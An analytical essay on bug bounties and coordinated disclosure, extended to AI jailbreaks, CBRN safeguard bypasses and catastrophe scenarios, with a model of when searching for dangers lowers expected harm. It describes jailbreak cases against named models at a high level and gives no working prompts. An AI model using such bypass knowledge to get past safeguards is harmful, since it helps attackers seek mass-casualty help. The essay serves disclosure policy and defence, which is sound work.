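# Incentives for finding catastrophic AI risks without spreading them

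## How red teaming, bug bounties and disclosure work

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or do harm so that its flaws can be fixed. Computer security specialists have done it for decades, and AI companies now use it on the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the work is attacking safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. A safeguard may be training that teaches the model to refuse, or a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads the conversation and blocks requests that look harmful. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Companies and governments worry most about jailbreaks that would help with cyberattacks or with CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons.

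Some red teamers work for the company whose system they attack. A company can also run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws to it. A finding is anything a researcher discovers, whether a software vulnerability, a jailbreak or an account of how an AI system could lead to mass harm. Any finding can help an attacker as readily as it helps the system's owner, so researchers customarily use coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the vendor first and the public later, usually after a fix or a set deadline. The agreed period in which the finding stays private is called the embargo.

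This custom came out of a long dispute between software companies, which wanted flaws kept secret, and researchers who believed in "full disclosure". Those researchers published everything at once because they thought attackers might already know of the flaws and only embarrassment made companies act. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has mediated between the two sides by passing reports to vendors and arranging when the public hears of them, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. Netscape offered cash and merchandise in 1995 for security bugs in a test version of its browser, and Mozilla began paying $500 for critical bugs in 2004, according to Decipher's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*. Google followed in 2010 with $1,337 a bug. Katie Moussouris, who launched Microsoft's first bounties, recalled on sec.today that about three years before the launch, the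 company's executives had vowed never to pay because researchers already sent them several hundred thousand free reports a year. OpenAI's first bounty, in 2023, covered flaws in the infrastructure around its models, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee noted in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). AI companies began paying for jailbreaks in 2024.

### One software flaw, from discovery to advisory

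On April 22, 2025, a researcher who goes by "Micky" reported a flaw in Google's Chrome browser. It was a sandbox escape, which lets hostile code out of the walled-off area where a browser runs whatever a website sends it. Google shipped a fix in mid-May, paid $250,000, the highest reward in its Chrome programme, and later made the details public, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*. (Google has since lowered its Chrome payouts because AI tools now find so many bugs, as SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports.)

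CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* divides coordinated vulnerability disclosure into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The finder has decisions to make in most of them, starting with whether to keep looking, since a bug hunter works unpaid until something turns up. Even then, the work may go unpaid because of rediscovery, in which a second party finds the same flaw independently. Under the rules in Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, only the first usable report of a bug can earn money, and a report earns nothing if Google's own automated testing hits the same bug within 48 hours. Outside bug hunters are therefore competing with Google itself, which found most of the 327 security flaws fixed in the Chrome release it announced in August (Google, 2026).

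A researcher who finds a flaw can report it, publish it, sell it or say nothing. Publishing immediately wins attention and puts pressure on the vendor, but it exposes every user until the flaw is fixed and usually forfeits the bounty. An exploit broker, a firm that buys working attacks and sells them to governments or other clients, may offer more money than the vendor. Google acknowledges this, but says that the broker's price includes "buying your silence" and that clients may use the attack against activists and dissidents. Saying nothing takes no effort and carries little legal risk, but it leaves the flaw unfixed, and the next person to find it could exploit it.

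Reports go through triage, where the vendor's staff check whether each one is valid and how serious it is, then send it to the people who can act on it. Google wants a proof of concept, a small file that triggers the bug, along with numbered steps to reproduce it. It may close a report that only argues a bug could exist. A researcher who has found a bug but has no working attack yet can report it now and send the attack within about six weeks, so the engineers can start early and the researcher keeps their place in the queue.

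Triage is also the part of bounty programs under most strain. Submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other firms, more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. In October Google paused its bounty for open-source software until 2027 because it was receiving many automated reports, most of them invalid, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*.

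Then engineers change the faulty code. A finder who supplies the change can earn a further $500 to $2,000. A panel sets the main reward only after the fix, which gives the finder a reason to stay quiet and helpful until then. When the fix ships, a flaw that affected the public version of the browser gets a CVE number, which identifies it in the shared public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The release notes list the reward, severity, finder and report date. The August 2026 notes list $25,000 for "Goodluck", who reported a critical flaw on March 27, and $2,000 for Young Min Kim of Seoul National University, who reported a medium-severity flaw in September 2021.

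Google holds back the technical details of a browser flaw until most users have updated, and opens most reports to the public 14 weeks after the fix. The finder can then give talks about the work, or take the credit under a pseudonym. The scheme depends on the proof of concept being of little use by then against an up-to-date browser, which no longer has the flaw.

### The same path for a dangerous jailbreak

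Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, think bounties could help keep AI safeguards sound, much as disclosure has helped ordinary software. The comparison between AI safeguards and ordinary software partly holds.

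In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had just released. Word of their report reached the US government, which put export controls on the model three days after its launch. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut the model off for everyone and restored it on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests, so by Anthropic's own account the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Even so, a report about one narrow jailbreak took a major product off the market for more than two weeks, which few browser bugs do.

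Amazon is a large company and a partner of Anthropic's, but a lone researcher with a jailbreak has the same options as Micky, on worse terms. Even looking for a jailbreak can break the developer's usage policy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to offer a concrete way to report one. For CBRN jailbreaks, the researcher must get into a bounty programme and sign an NDA (non-disclosure agreement), a contract that forbids participants to reveal their findings. Both writers have reported jailbreaks themselves and write partly out of frustration, but a wider survey of company policies is consistent with their account. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) found that 82% of AI vendors had no disclosure policy specific to AI, and that policies were more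 likely to exclude a problem described as a "jailbreak" than one described as an ordinary security breach. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many jailbreakers therefore post their work on X. They add that Anthropic itself has warned that a lack of well-paid channels could push others towards a black market.

Anthropic responded to the Amazon jailbreak by training a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. A software patch normally removes the faulty code, whereas a new classifier only makes the jailbreak less likely to work. Cattell and colleagues attribute this difference to the models, which behave probabilistically and have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. They add that users of a hosted model cannot see which version they are using, and cannot reproduce a problem once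 the company has changed something. A finder may therefore be unable to prove later that the flaw was real, or to check that it is gone. AISI developed a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, but after OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, even AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

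The law firm Burges Salmon describes two earlier tests of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws that could let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and found more than a dozen weaknesses. Its findings led to retrained classifiers, product changes and new policy enforcement.

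There is disagreement about how long such repairs need to take. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's two-week turnaround supports their view, but only for one known technique. Anthropic's draft severity scale, published in July 2026, allows for the possibility that some jailbreaks have no near-term fix because they exploit something fundamental in how the model works. A hosted model is easier to repair than a browser in one respect, because the company changes its own servers and every user gets the fix at once.

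**Other companies' models.** A jailbreak that works on one developer's model may also work on a rival's. Software has a similar problem because many products share the same libraries, and Google keeps a report closed while other projects that depend on the same library remain unfixed. But a library's maintainers can fix it at the source, whereas rival AI models have no shared part to repair, so each company has to build its own defence. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) therefore calls for coordination centres that would route reports to everyone affected. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, notes that companies do not pass reports on by default, so the person who finds a universal flaw must notify each company separately. An NDA with the first company may leave it unclear whether the finder is allowed to do so.

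**Published weights.** Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download, and no one can recall them afterwards. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026), commenting on a US government test of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, notes that disclosure must now account for uncontrolled copies that users have trained further. Outdated browsers also stay in use, but their owners are the likely victims and so have good reason to update, while a person who wants to misuse an open model controls the copy and will keep the one that works. An embargo on a jailbreak of such a model therefore gives people time to issue warnings and prepare other defences, rather than time to develop a fix.

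Google can ask researchers to prove a bug with a file that triggers it, because its engineers can handle the file safely. With a CBRN jailbreak, the natural proof is the model's answer, which may amount to usable instructions if the jailbreak works well. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from true information becoming known. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots, some of them redacted, of the model explaining how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Redaction guards against a leak but gives the company less to check. For some material, such as sexual images of children, possessing the evidence can be a crime whatever the researcher's motive. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting forms ignored this problem.

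Retraining the filter does not make the dangerous text any less useful to a would-be poisoner. In the Chrome programme, Google allows permanent secrecy only rarely, case by case. For the hazardous part of a CBRN finding, permanent secrecy may have to be the rule, with managed access, in which the holder gives the details only to vetted people who have a reason to see them.

### Safeguard flaws, dangerous capabilities and catastrophe scenarios

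Jailbreaks are the AI findings that most resemble software bugs. They are flaws in a safeguard whose owner can usually do something about them, and a tester can repeat the attack and count how often it succeeds. Paying for each valid report therefore makes sense, though deciding which report identified a flaw first is harder than with code, because two differently worded prompts may exploit the same weakness.

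A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can do when no safeguard stops it. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and, separately, evidence that the model had a dangerous capability. It could carry out attacks on poorly defended simulated networks, though it failed in a simulation of an industrial control system. OpenAI has no patch for hacking skill, which defenders also want. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rates three new models as "High" in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and uses safeguards built around them to address the risk.

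Whether a capability matters also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could have found the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been alarming, but a model that finds it today adds nothing, because every scanner finds it too. Capability testers therefore need a baseline, and finding that a model can't do something is often as valuable as finding that it can. A bounty that pays only for alarming results would give a biased picture of what models can do, so it is better to pay for the testing itself, whatever it finds.

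A catastrophe scenario describes how an AI system could lead to mass harm, and it may not point to a single fixable flaw. The nearest term in the reporting literature is "hazard", which Longpre and colleagues define as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. A scenario might involve several companies' models, a weakness in public health and a government that reacts too slowly. No vendor would then be responsible for the problem, and no engineer could reproduce it. Judges would have to decide whether the scenario is plausible and new by reading it. A software vendor can announce a flaw without revealing how to exploit it, but someone reporting a scenario can't always do the same, because in some scenarios the idea itself is the dangerous part.

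### What a reward scheme has to achieve

For any kind of finding, a single scheme has to persuade people to search, to report privately and soon, and to publish only what is safe. Chrome's rules do this fairly well. The bounty encourages people to search, and rewarding the first report encourages them to report quickly. Finders lose the bounty if they publish too early, and they get public credit at the end. These incentives are compatible because the fix removes most of the danger, so the vendor then has little reason to keep the finder quiet.

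For AI findings, keeping hazardous details secret can conflict with attracting and rewarding researchers. A strict NDA helps keep hazardous text from spreading, but it denies researchers credit and deters some of the people best able to help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one commenter with a professional interest in OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5, who wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A looser agreement lets researchers warn other developers and build a reputation, but a method may get out before every affected company has a defence. Larger prizes attract more researchers, which means more people hold a working jailbreak while the company decides whether to pay.

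OpenAI has also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This may reduce its need for outsiders, but it gives the company no leverage over those who search anyway. CERT/CC, which has dealt with outside finders for decades, advises that rewarding good behaviour usually works better than punishing bad behaviour. That advice is harder to follow when a company rejects a report, because the finder still has the jailbreak and has no payment to lose.

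## When searching for a danger does more good than harm

Paying people to look for dangers makes sense only if looking lowers the expected harm. A search may lead to a fix, but its findings can also leak. Eric Rescorla raised this problem for ordinary software in 2005, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, and argued that finding and patching flaws did little good in the long run. Whether searching for a given danger lowers the expected harm depends mostly on three probabilities.

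### A simple test

Suppose a danger exists and nobody has found it yet. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker finds it unaided, *l* the chance that a search leaks it to someone who would use it, and *f* the chance that a report brings a fix in time. Without a search, the chance of harm is *p*. With one, an attacker can learn of the danger either by finding it or through a leak. If those two events are independent, the chance of at least one of them is *p* + *l* − *pl*, where subtracting *pl* avoids counting twice the cases in which both happen. Assume too that the attacker's knowledge matters only when no timely fix comes, which has probability 1 − *f*. Searching then lowers expected harm when

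(1 − *f*)(*p* + *l* − *pl*) < *p*.

Solving for *f* shows that a search breaks even when the success rate for fixes is *l*(1 − *p*) / (*p* + *l* − *pl*). The chance that the search finds anything does not affect this threshold, because a search that finds nothing leaves the risk at *p*.

If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a danger alone and a search has a 5% chance of leaking it, the search raises the attacker's chance of learning of it to 14.5%. A fix must then work at least 31% of the time to offset the added risk. If the attacker's own chance is only 1%, the same leak risk raises it almost sixfold, to 5.95%, and the fix must work about 83% of the time. At 0.1%, the fix must work 98% of the time. As a rule of thumb, when attackers are unlikely to find a danger alone and a fix has an even chance of working, searching helps if a leak is less likely than an attacker's own discovery.

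Searching for unusual dangers is therefore the hardest to justify. An attacker may never think of an unusual route to mass harm, and a quick fix is unlikely if no single company is responsible for the danger. A contest that rewards catastrophe scenarios for their originality would tend to pay most for those with the lowest *p*. If *p* is 1% and the chance of a fix is 50%, the organisers would have to keep the chance of a leak below about 1% for the contest to do more good than harm.

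Models with published weights pose another problem because users keep their copies, so *f* is close to zero after release. If *f* is zero, the left side of the inequality is at least *p*, and a search does harm whenever it has any chance of leaking. Developers can avoid this by searching before release, while they can still retrain or withhold the model. After release, a warning may still let others prepare, including the firms that screen orders for dangerous biological materials. Then *f* is the share of the harm that their preparations prevent, and the thresholds stay the same.

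The inequality understates the value of searching because it leaves out two benefits. The first is deterrence. An attacker who expects researchers to find and close a hole within weeks has less reason to spend months looking for one, so an ongoing search programme may lower *p* even for dangers that nobody has looked into. The second is that a search can improve defences in general, as when a report about one jailbreak leads to a classifier that blocks others like it.

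Searching is harder to justify, however, if a leaked finding would do more damage than what an attacker would find alone. The leak may include a working proof, while an attacker who starts from nothing may produce something cruder. If the leaked version would do twice the damage, the fix in the first example has to succeed 49% of the time instead of 31%.

### How often a second person finds the same flaw

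Most of the evidence on *p* comes from software, where researchers can count rediscoveries. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined 207 exploits, or working attacks, and the secret flaws they relied on. The exploits came from a private research group, which the study calls BUSBY, and covered 2002 to 2016. Ablon and Bogart divided the period into intervals. At the end of each one, they counted how many of the group's flaws other people had found and made public, and removed those from the stock before the next interval. The median share rediscovered was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. With all 14 years as a single interval, the share was 40%. Exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months.

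Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got higher figures from public records. They examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted those that two separate parties had reported. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. An earlier version of the paper had put the Chrome rate about three percentage points higher, partly because Google's automated testing system had filed duplicates of its own reports. The team then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand.

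If we hold the chance of a leak at 5%, the result of the test depends heavily on which study's rate we use as *p*.

| Source of the rate | Rate, taken as *p* | Fix must succeed at least |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, 90 days | 0.87% | 85% |
| Ablon and Bogart, one year | 5.7% | 45% |
| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 10.8% | 29% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 15% |
| Ablon and Bogart, 14 years | 40% | 7% |

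Much of the gap comes from which flaws each team counted. BUSBY contained flaws that skilled people had turned into working attacks, and Ablon and Bogart suggest that such people look for different flaws and use different techniques than people who hunt for bugs to report. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that someone had already reported to the vendor, which probably include more of the flaws that are easy to find. They also studied only open-source software, whereas about 60% of BUSBY's flaws were in closed-source products. They had far more data than BUSBY, whose records had usable dates for only 127 exploits.

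Neither team measured *p* directly, because attackers don't report what they find. Herr and colleagues could count a second discovery only if someone reported it before the patch came out and the vendor recorded it, which vendors sometimes fail to do. Two teams independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. In slides for a talk on the RAND study, Ablon noted that it would be ideal to compare several private stockpiles with one another, instead of comparing one stockpile with public knowledge. The RAND figures are probably the better guide to a danger that takes rare expertise to find. Herr and colleagues' higher figures seem closer for a jailbreak of a popular chatbot, which thousands of people are testing for weaknesses.

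**Rediscovery by AI tools.** Both studies predate the AI tools that now find many software flaws, and there are signs that rediscovery has become more common. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports a rising rate. The company gave this as a reason for shortening its disclosure deadlines but published no figure. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, wrote on a security mailing list that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws to Red Hat within the embargo. Lang cited this to support treating any flaw found with a language model as already public. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported more than once. That is higher than any of the 2017 rates for a single product, but it is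 one developer's impression.

Two experiments in 2026 tested rediscovery directly, with apparently very different results. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave ten cheap AI models the source files containing 95 flaws that an AI tool had already found. The best model found 65 of them (68%) in four passes. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 for a total of $66, or less than a dollar a flaw. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) ran a similar test on six flaws linked to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and its three models succeeded in only 6 of 54 attempts.

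Much of this difference comes from how the studies counted successes and which flaws they chose. Simecek and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its four passes found the flaw, while David and Gervais counted each attempt separately. When one successful attempt is enough for credit, the best model in David and Gervais's test, GPT-5.5, found two of six flaws, or 33%. All six of these Mythos flaws were in low-level systems code, which the cheap models also found hard. The median model in *HoF-Bench* found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript programs but only 31% of those in C, the language of much systems software. David and Gervais's weaker results may also reflect older models, since they list the model they call Claude Opus 4.7 under an identifier from May 2025.

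In both experiments the models knew which files to read, which an attacker usually wouldn't, so the results are best read as the chance of rediscovery once someone is already looking in the right place. Simecek and colleagues also work for AISLE, the company whose tool first found the 95 flaws in their study. The choice of where to look can make a large difference to which flaws a search finds. According to PentesterLab (2026), Anthropic had 45 agents coordinate a search of 15 open-source projects through a shared forum, and compared them with agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code. The two approaches found surprisingly few of the same flaws. The total number of discoveries can therefore grow quickly while the chance of a second party finding any particular flaw stays modest.

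A rediscovery rate can overstate *p* as well as understate it, because many rediscoverers are honest researchers. A high rate also doesn't mean that attackers use what they find. CyberScoop reports that the security firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws found with AI help in the first half of 2026, and that attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%). That was about the same rate as for all flaws.

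AI is changing *f* too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, concludes that AI agents can now find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help. This probably strengthens the case for searching in ordinary software, because attackers are more likely to find a flaw on their own and defenders can repair it faster. None of these studies covers jailbreaks or catastrophe scenarios, and agents can't patch a weakness in public health the way they patch code.

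### What can leak, and from whom

There is much less evidence on *l*. In the best-known case, which Herr and colleagues cite, the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. One of the flaws in the agency's collection made the WannaCry worm possible. This is a bad sign, because the agency specialises in secrecy.

Dangerous information can leak without anyone stealing a file. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the ways true information can do harm, and the definitions here come from a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *types of information hazards*. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to known facts or ideas and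 so helps an attacker pick out the ones that matter. Bostrom also described template hazards, which come from giving people an example to copy.

Redaction works well only against the first of these categories. A company can black out the dangerous lines of a CBRN jailbreak report and keep the full text under managed access. But if the danger is the idea, the report's title may give it away. A discovery can also attract attention even if nobody shares the report. After the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5, anyone following the news could work out that somebody had found a way past its safeguards. Catastrophe scenarios often consist only of an idea, so each new reader adds to the risk.

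The result of the test depends heavily on how many people see a finding. If each person who knows of it has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, *l* is about 5% with five people and about 40% with fifty. With *p* at 10%, that increase raises the success rate required of fixes from 31% to 78%. A programme can invite many people to search and still keep *l* lower by limiting who sees each finding.

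People may also release a finding on purpose because they think it will do good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which several people can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic person effectively decides for everyone, so someone will take the step more often than is best, even when all of them care only about the common good.

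Suppose five researchers independently find the same dangerous method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each judges this correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If each acts alone, all five hold back only 59% of the time (0.9^5), so at least one publishes the method 41% of the time. With ten researchers, this rises to 65%. If the five voted and followed the majority, the method would be published only if at least three were wrong, which happens less than 1% of the time.

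Requiring everyone to agree can also block useful warnings. If publishing would do good, the same five researchers would all approve only 59% of the time, and otherwise at least one would mistakenly object. Bostrom and colleagues favour a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position defer more to the group. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on the forum GreaterWrong, defends people who act alone and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle.

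The dispute over full disclosure in software partly supports this reply, since researchers who published without permission put pressure on secretive vendors. But a vendor could still patch a flaw that a researcher had published too early, and no patch exists for published weapon instructions. Deferring to the group therefore makes more sense for such instructions, at least if the group includes people with no stake in hiding the company's failings.

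### Whether publication favours attackers

Publishing a finding before a fix exists sets *l* to 1, which reduces the test to *f* > 1 − *p*. If the chance of unaided discovery is 10%, a fix has to arrive in time in more than 90% of cases. Software can sometimes meet that standard. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that AI often can't, and that AI researchers had borrowed their views on openness too readily from computer security.

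Shevlane and Dafoe start from what attackers and defenders each gain by reading a publication. Attackers gain little if they already have the knowledge, could soon work it out, or can't apply it. Publication most helps attackers in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders gain if the publication tells them something new, enough of them work on a solution, and an effective solution exists that is easy to spread.

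Software does well on these criteria. Flaws are fairly easy to find independently, engineers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Mechanical locks do badly. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The researcher saw no simple, fully effective fix short of replacing the whole system, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. Nuclear engineering does worse still, because knowing how to build a centrifuge doesn't help people build better bunkers.

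Shevlane and Dafoe consider AI misuse more like the case of the locks, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, for example, exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice. No company can patch that habit, and most people wouldn't want to lose it. Detectors might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade them, and checking every call would mean surveillance and false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They leave aside the other benefits of open science, which might still outweigh the harm.

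Researchers who built text generators made the opposing case in 2019, after OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published the code. They argued that attackers could easily build such a model and that defenders needed one to study. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, made a similar argument about access for researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, replicated GPT-2 and released their version to show that withholding it was futile. Gokaslan also objected that OpenAI's delay lasted several months, when software researchers often wait only about one.

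In terms of the test, these researchers claimed that *p* was already high and that openness would raise *f*. For GPT-2, Gokaslan and Cohen's replication is good evidence for the first claim. But Shevlane and Dafoe reply that rebuilding a model from a published paper is much easier than having the original idea, and that the most capable attackers are a poor guide to what others can do. They also reject the common argument that a researcher may as well publish because someone else soon will. If everyone reasoned that way, everything would be published, so they think researchers should ask which policy they would want the whole field to follow. On this view, *p* should cover only what attackers would discover for themselves, not what other researchers might publish.

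The Grover results partly support both sides. A model that writes fake news can also help to detect it, as Zellers and colleagues hoped. But when they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new examples.

Since that debate, AI has widened the Goldilocks zone to include less skilled people. In Ablon and Bogart's data, BUSBY's specialists took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. *SoK* reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released in August 2026, built complete exploits for browser flaws at nearly the rate of Mythos Preview on one benchmark. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model privately. Someone who could never have written an exploit may now be able to produce one from a published description that once helped only specialists.

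## How rewards steer what researchers look for

Some dangers are far more worth searching for than others, and a company that pays for findings influences which ones people pursue. A bug hunter whose income depends on results can compare targets by their expected pay per hour:

chance of finding a flaw × chance of reporting it first × reward ÷ hours spent.

Take a researcher choosing between two targets at Google. One is the website of a small company that Google has bought, where a flaw in the access controls earns $500. The researcher has a 50% chance of finding one in 10 hours, but other people are looking too, so the chance of reporting it first is only 40%. The expected payment is 0.5 × 0.4 × $500 = $100, or $10 an hour. The other target is a major Google service, where a flaw that let outsiders run code on Google's servers earned $31,337 until July 2024. The researcher has a 5% chance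 of finding one in 200 hours and, because few people can, a 90% chance of being first. That works out at $1,410, or about $7 an hour, so the small website is the better choice. (The rewards are real, but the probabilities and hours are only illustrations.)

Google then raised the reward for the second flaw to $101,010, which brought the expected pay to about $23 an hour. This researcher would switch at any reward above about $44,000. A rise to only $40,000 would have made Google pay more for each flaw without changing where the researcher looked.

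The average doesn't show how risky the hard target is. Even at the new price, a researcher who spends five working weeks on it has a 95.5% chance of earning nothing. Someone with rent to pay may stick with the small website, while a professional who works on many targets can afford the failures.

The sum also covers only what somebody pays for. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 for employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Because a worker's time is limited, paying more for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one, even if the unmeasured one matters more. A school that pays teachers for test scores, for example, may get less of the creative thinking that tests don't measure. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer can sometimes do better by paying a flat wage or by giving the two tasks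 to different people.

Most bug hunters earn no flat wage, so they have even less reason to do work that is normally unpaid, such as checking a report carefully before sending it, examining a system that has no bounty, or recording that a thorough search found nothing.

### What happened when Google tripled its top reward

The best evidence on how researchers respond to pay comes from Google's increase in bug bounty rewards. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies the increase using the company's private records. All six authors have positions at Google. The company had barely changed the rewards in its main programme since 2013. In July 2024 it roughly tripled them for the most important targets and left them unchanged for the least important.

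The team counted 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024. For comparison, they used two Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software. Those two received reports of 367 vulnerabilities from 199 researchers. The team left out findings from grants and in-person events, which Google often aims at its best researchers.

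They first compared the average monthly number of bugs before and after the increase. Then they used a regression discontinuity design, which fits one trend line to the months before a change and another to the months after, and measures the gap between the lines at the time of the change. Because a hard bug can take months to find, they also tested whether the slope of the trend changed.

Finally, they calculated elasticities, meaning the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average payment per bug. At an elasticity of 1, doubling the payment doubles the number of bugs. They estimated the uncertainty of each elasticity by recalculating it on 500 random resamples of the bugs, which gave the 95% intervals below. "Tier 0" is Google's label for targets where a flaw could have global impact, and "exceptional merit" marks reports that its reviewers singled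 out for quality.

| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Exceptional merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

Overall, Google paid 177% more per bug and received 37% more bugs. The response was much larger for the targets whose rewards had risen most. Tier 0 discoveries rose from roughly one every three months to more than three a month, but that is still only about 20 bugs in half a year, so the interval for Tier 0's elasticity is wide. The interval for exceptional reports is also wide and includes values well below 1. Tier 0 is the only high-value category whose elasticity is clearly above 1.

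The average payment is also an imperfect measure of price, because it depends on which bugs researchers find. In the two comparison programmes, it rose by 76% even though Google had not changed their rewards. When researchers move to better-paid bugs, the average payment rises even if no individual reward does, so the overall elasticity of 0.21 probably understates how strongly they respond to rewards.

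Some of the new effort seems to have shifted from mid-value bugs. Tier 2, which covers Google's ordinary applications, fell from about 29% of bugs to 14%. Its rewards had also risen, but by less. Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict this shift, and Google may welcome it, since mid-value bugs take staff time to process. The share of bugs in the lowest tier did not fall.

The response was surprisingly weak for severe bugs, given that the average payment for them more than tripled. One explanation is that researchers can choose which service to attack but have much less control over how severe the bugs they find will be. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which bonuses improved work only when workers believed that effort would make a difference. If the same holds for bug hunters, rewards influence which services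 they attack more than the severity of the bugs they find.

The increase in rewards led veterans, meaning anyone who had sent Google a report before, to find more of the Tier 0 bugs and write more of the exceptional reports. The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but the later ones included a small group who found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. Nobody in this group had moved over from another Google programme. They may have been more skilled, worked harder because the pay was better, or left another company's bounty. The data can't separate these explanations, and the last would mean that Google gained partly because another company lost researchers.

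Wang and colleagues think most participants are "incidental" researchers, who come across bugs while using Google's products. These people need enough money to make writing a report worth the trouble, but a larger prize doesn't make them come across more bugs. Professionals, for whom bounties are a major source of income, respond more strongly to larger prizes.

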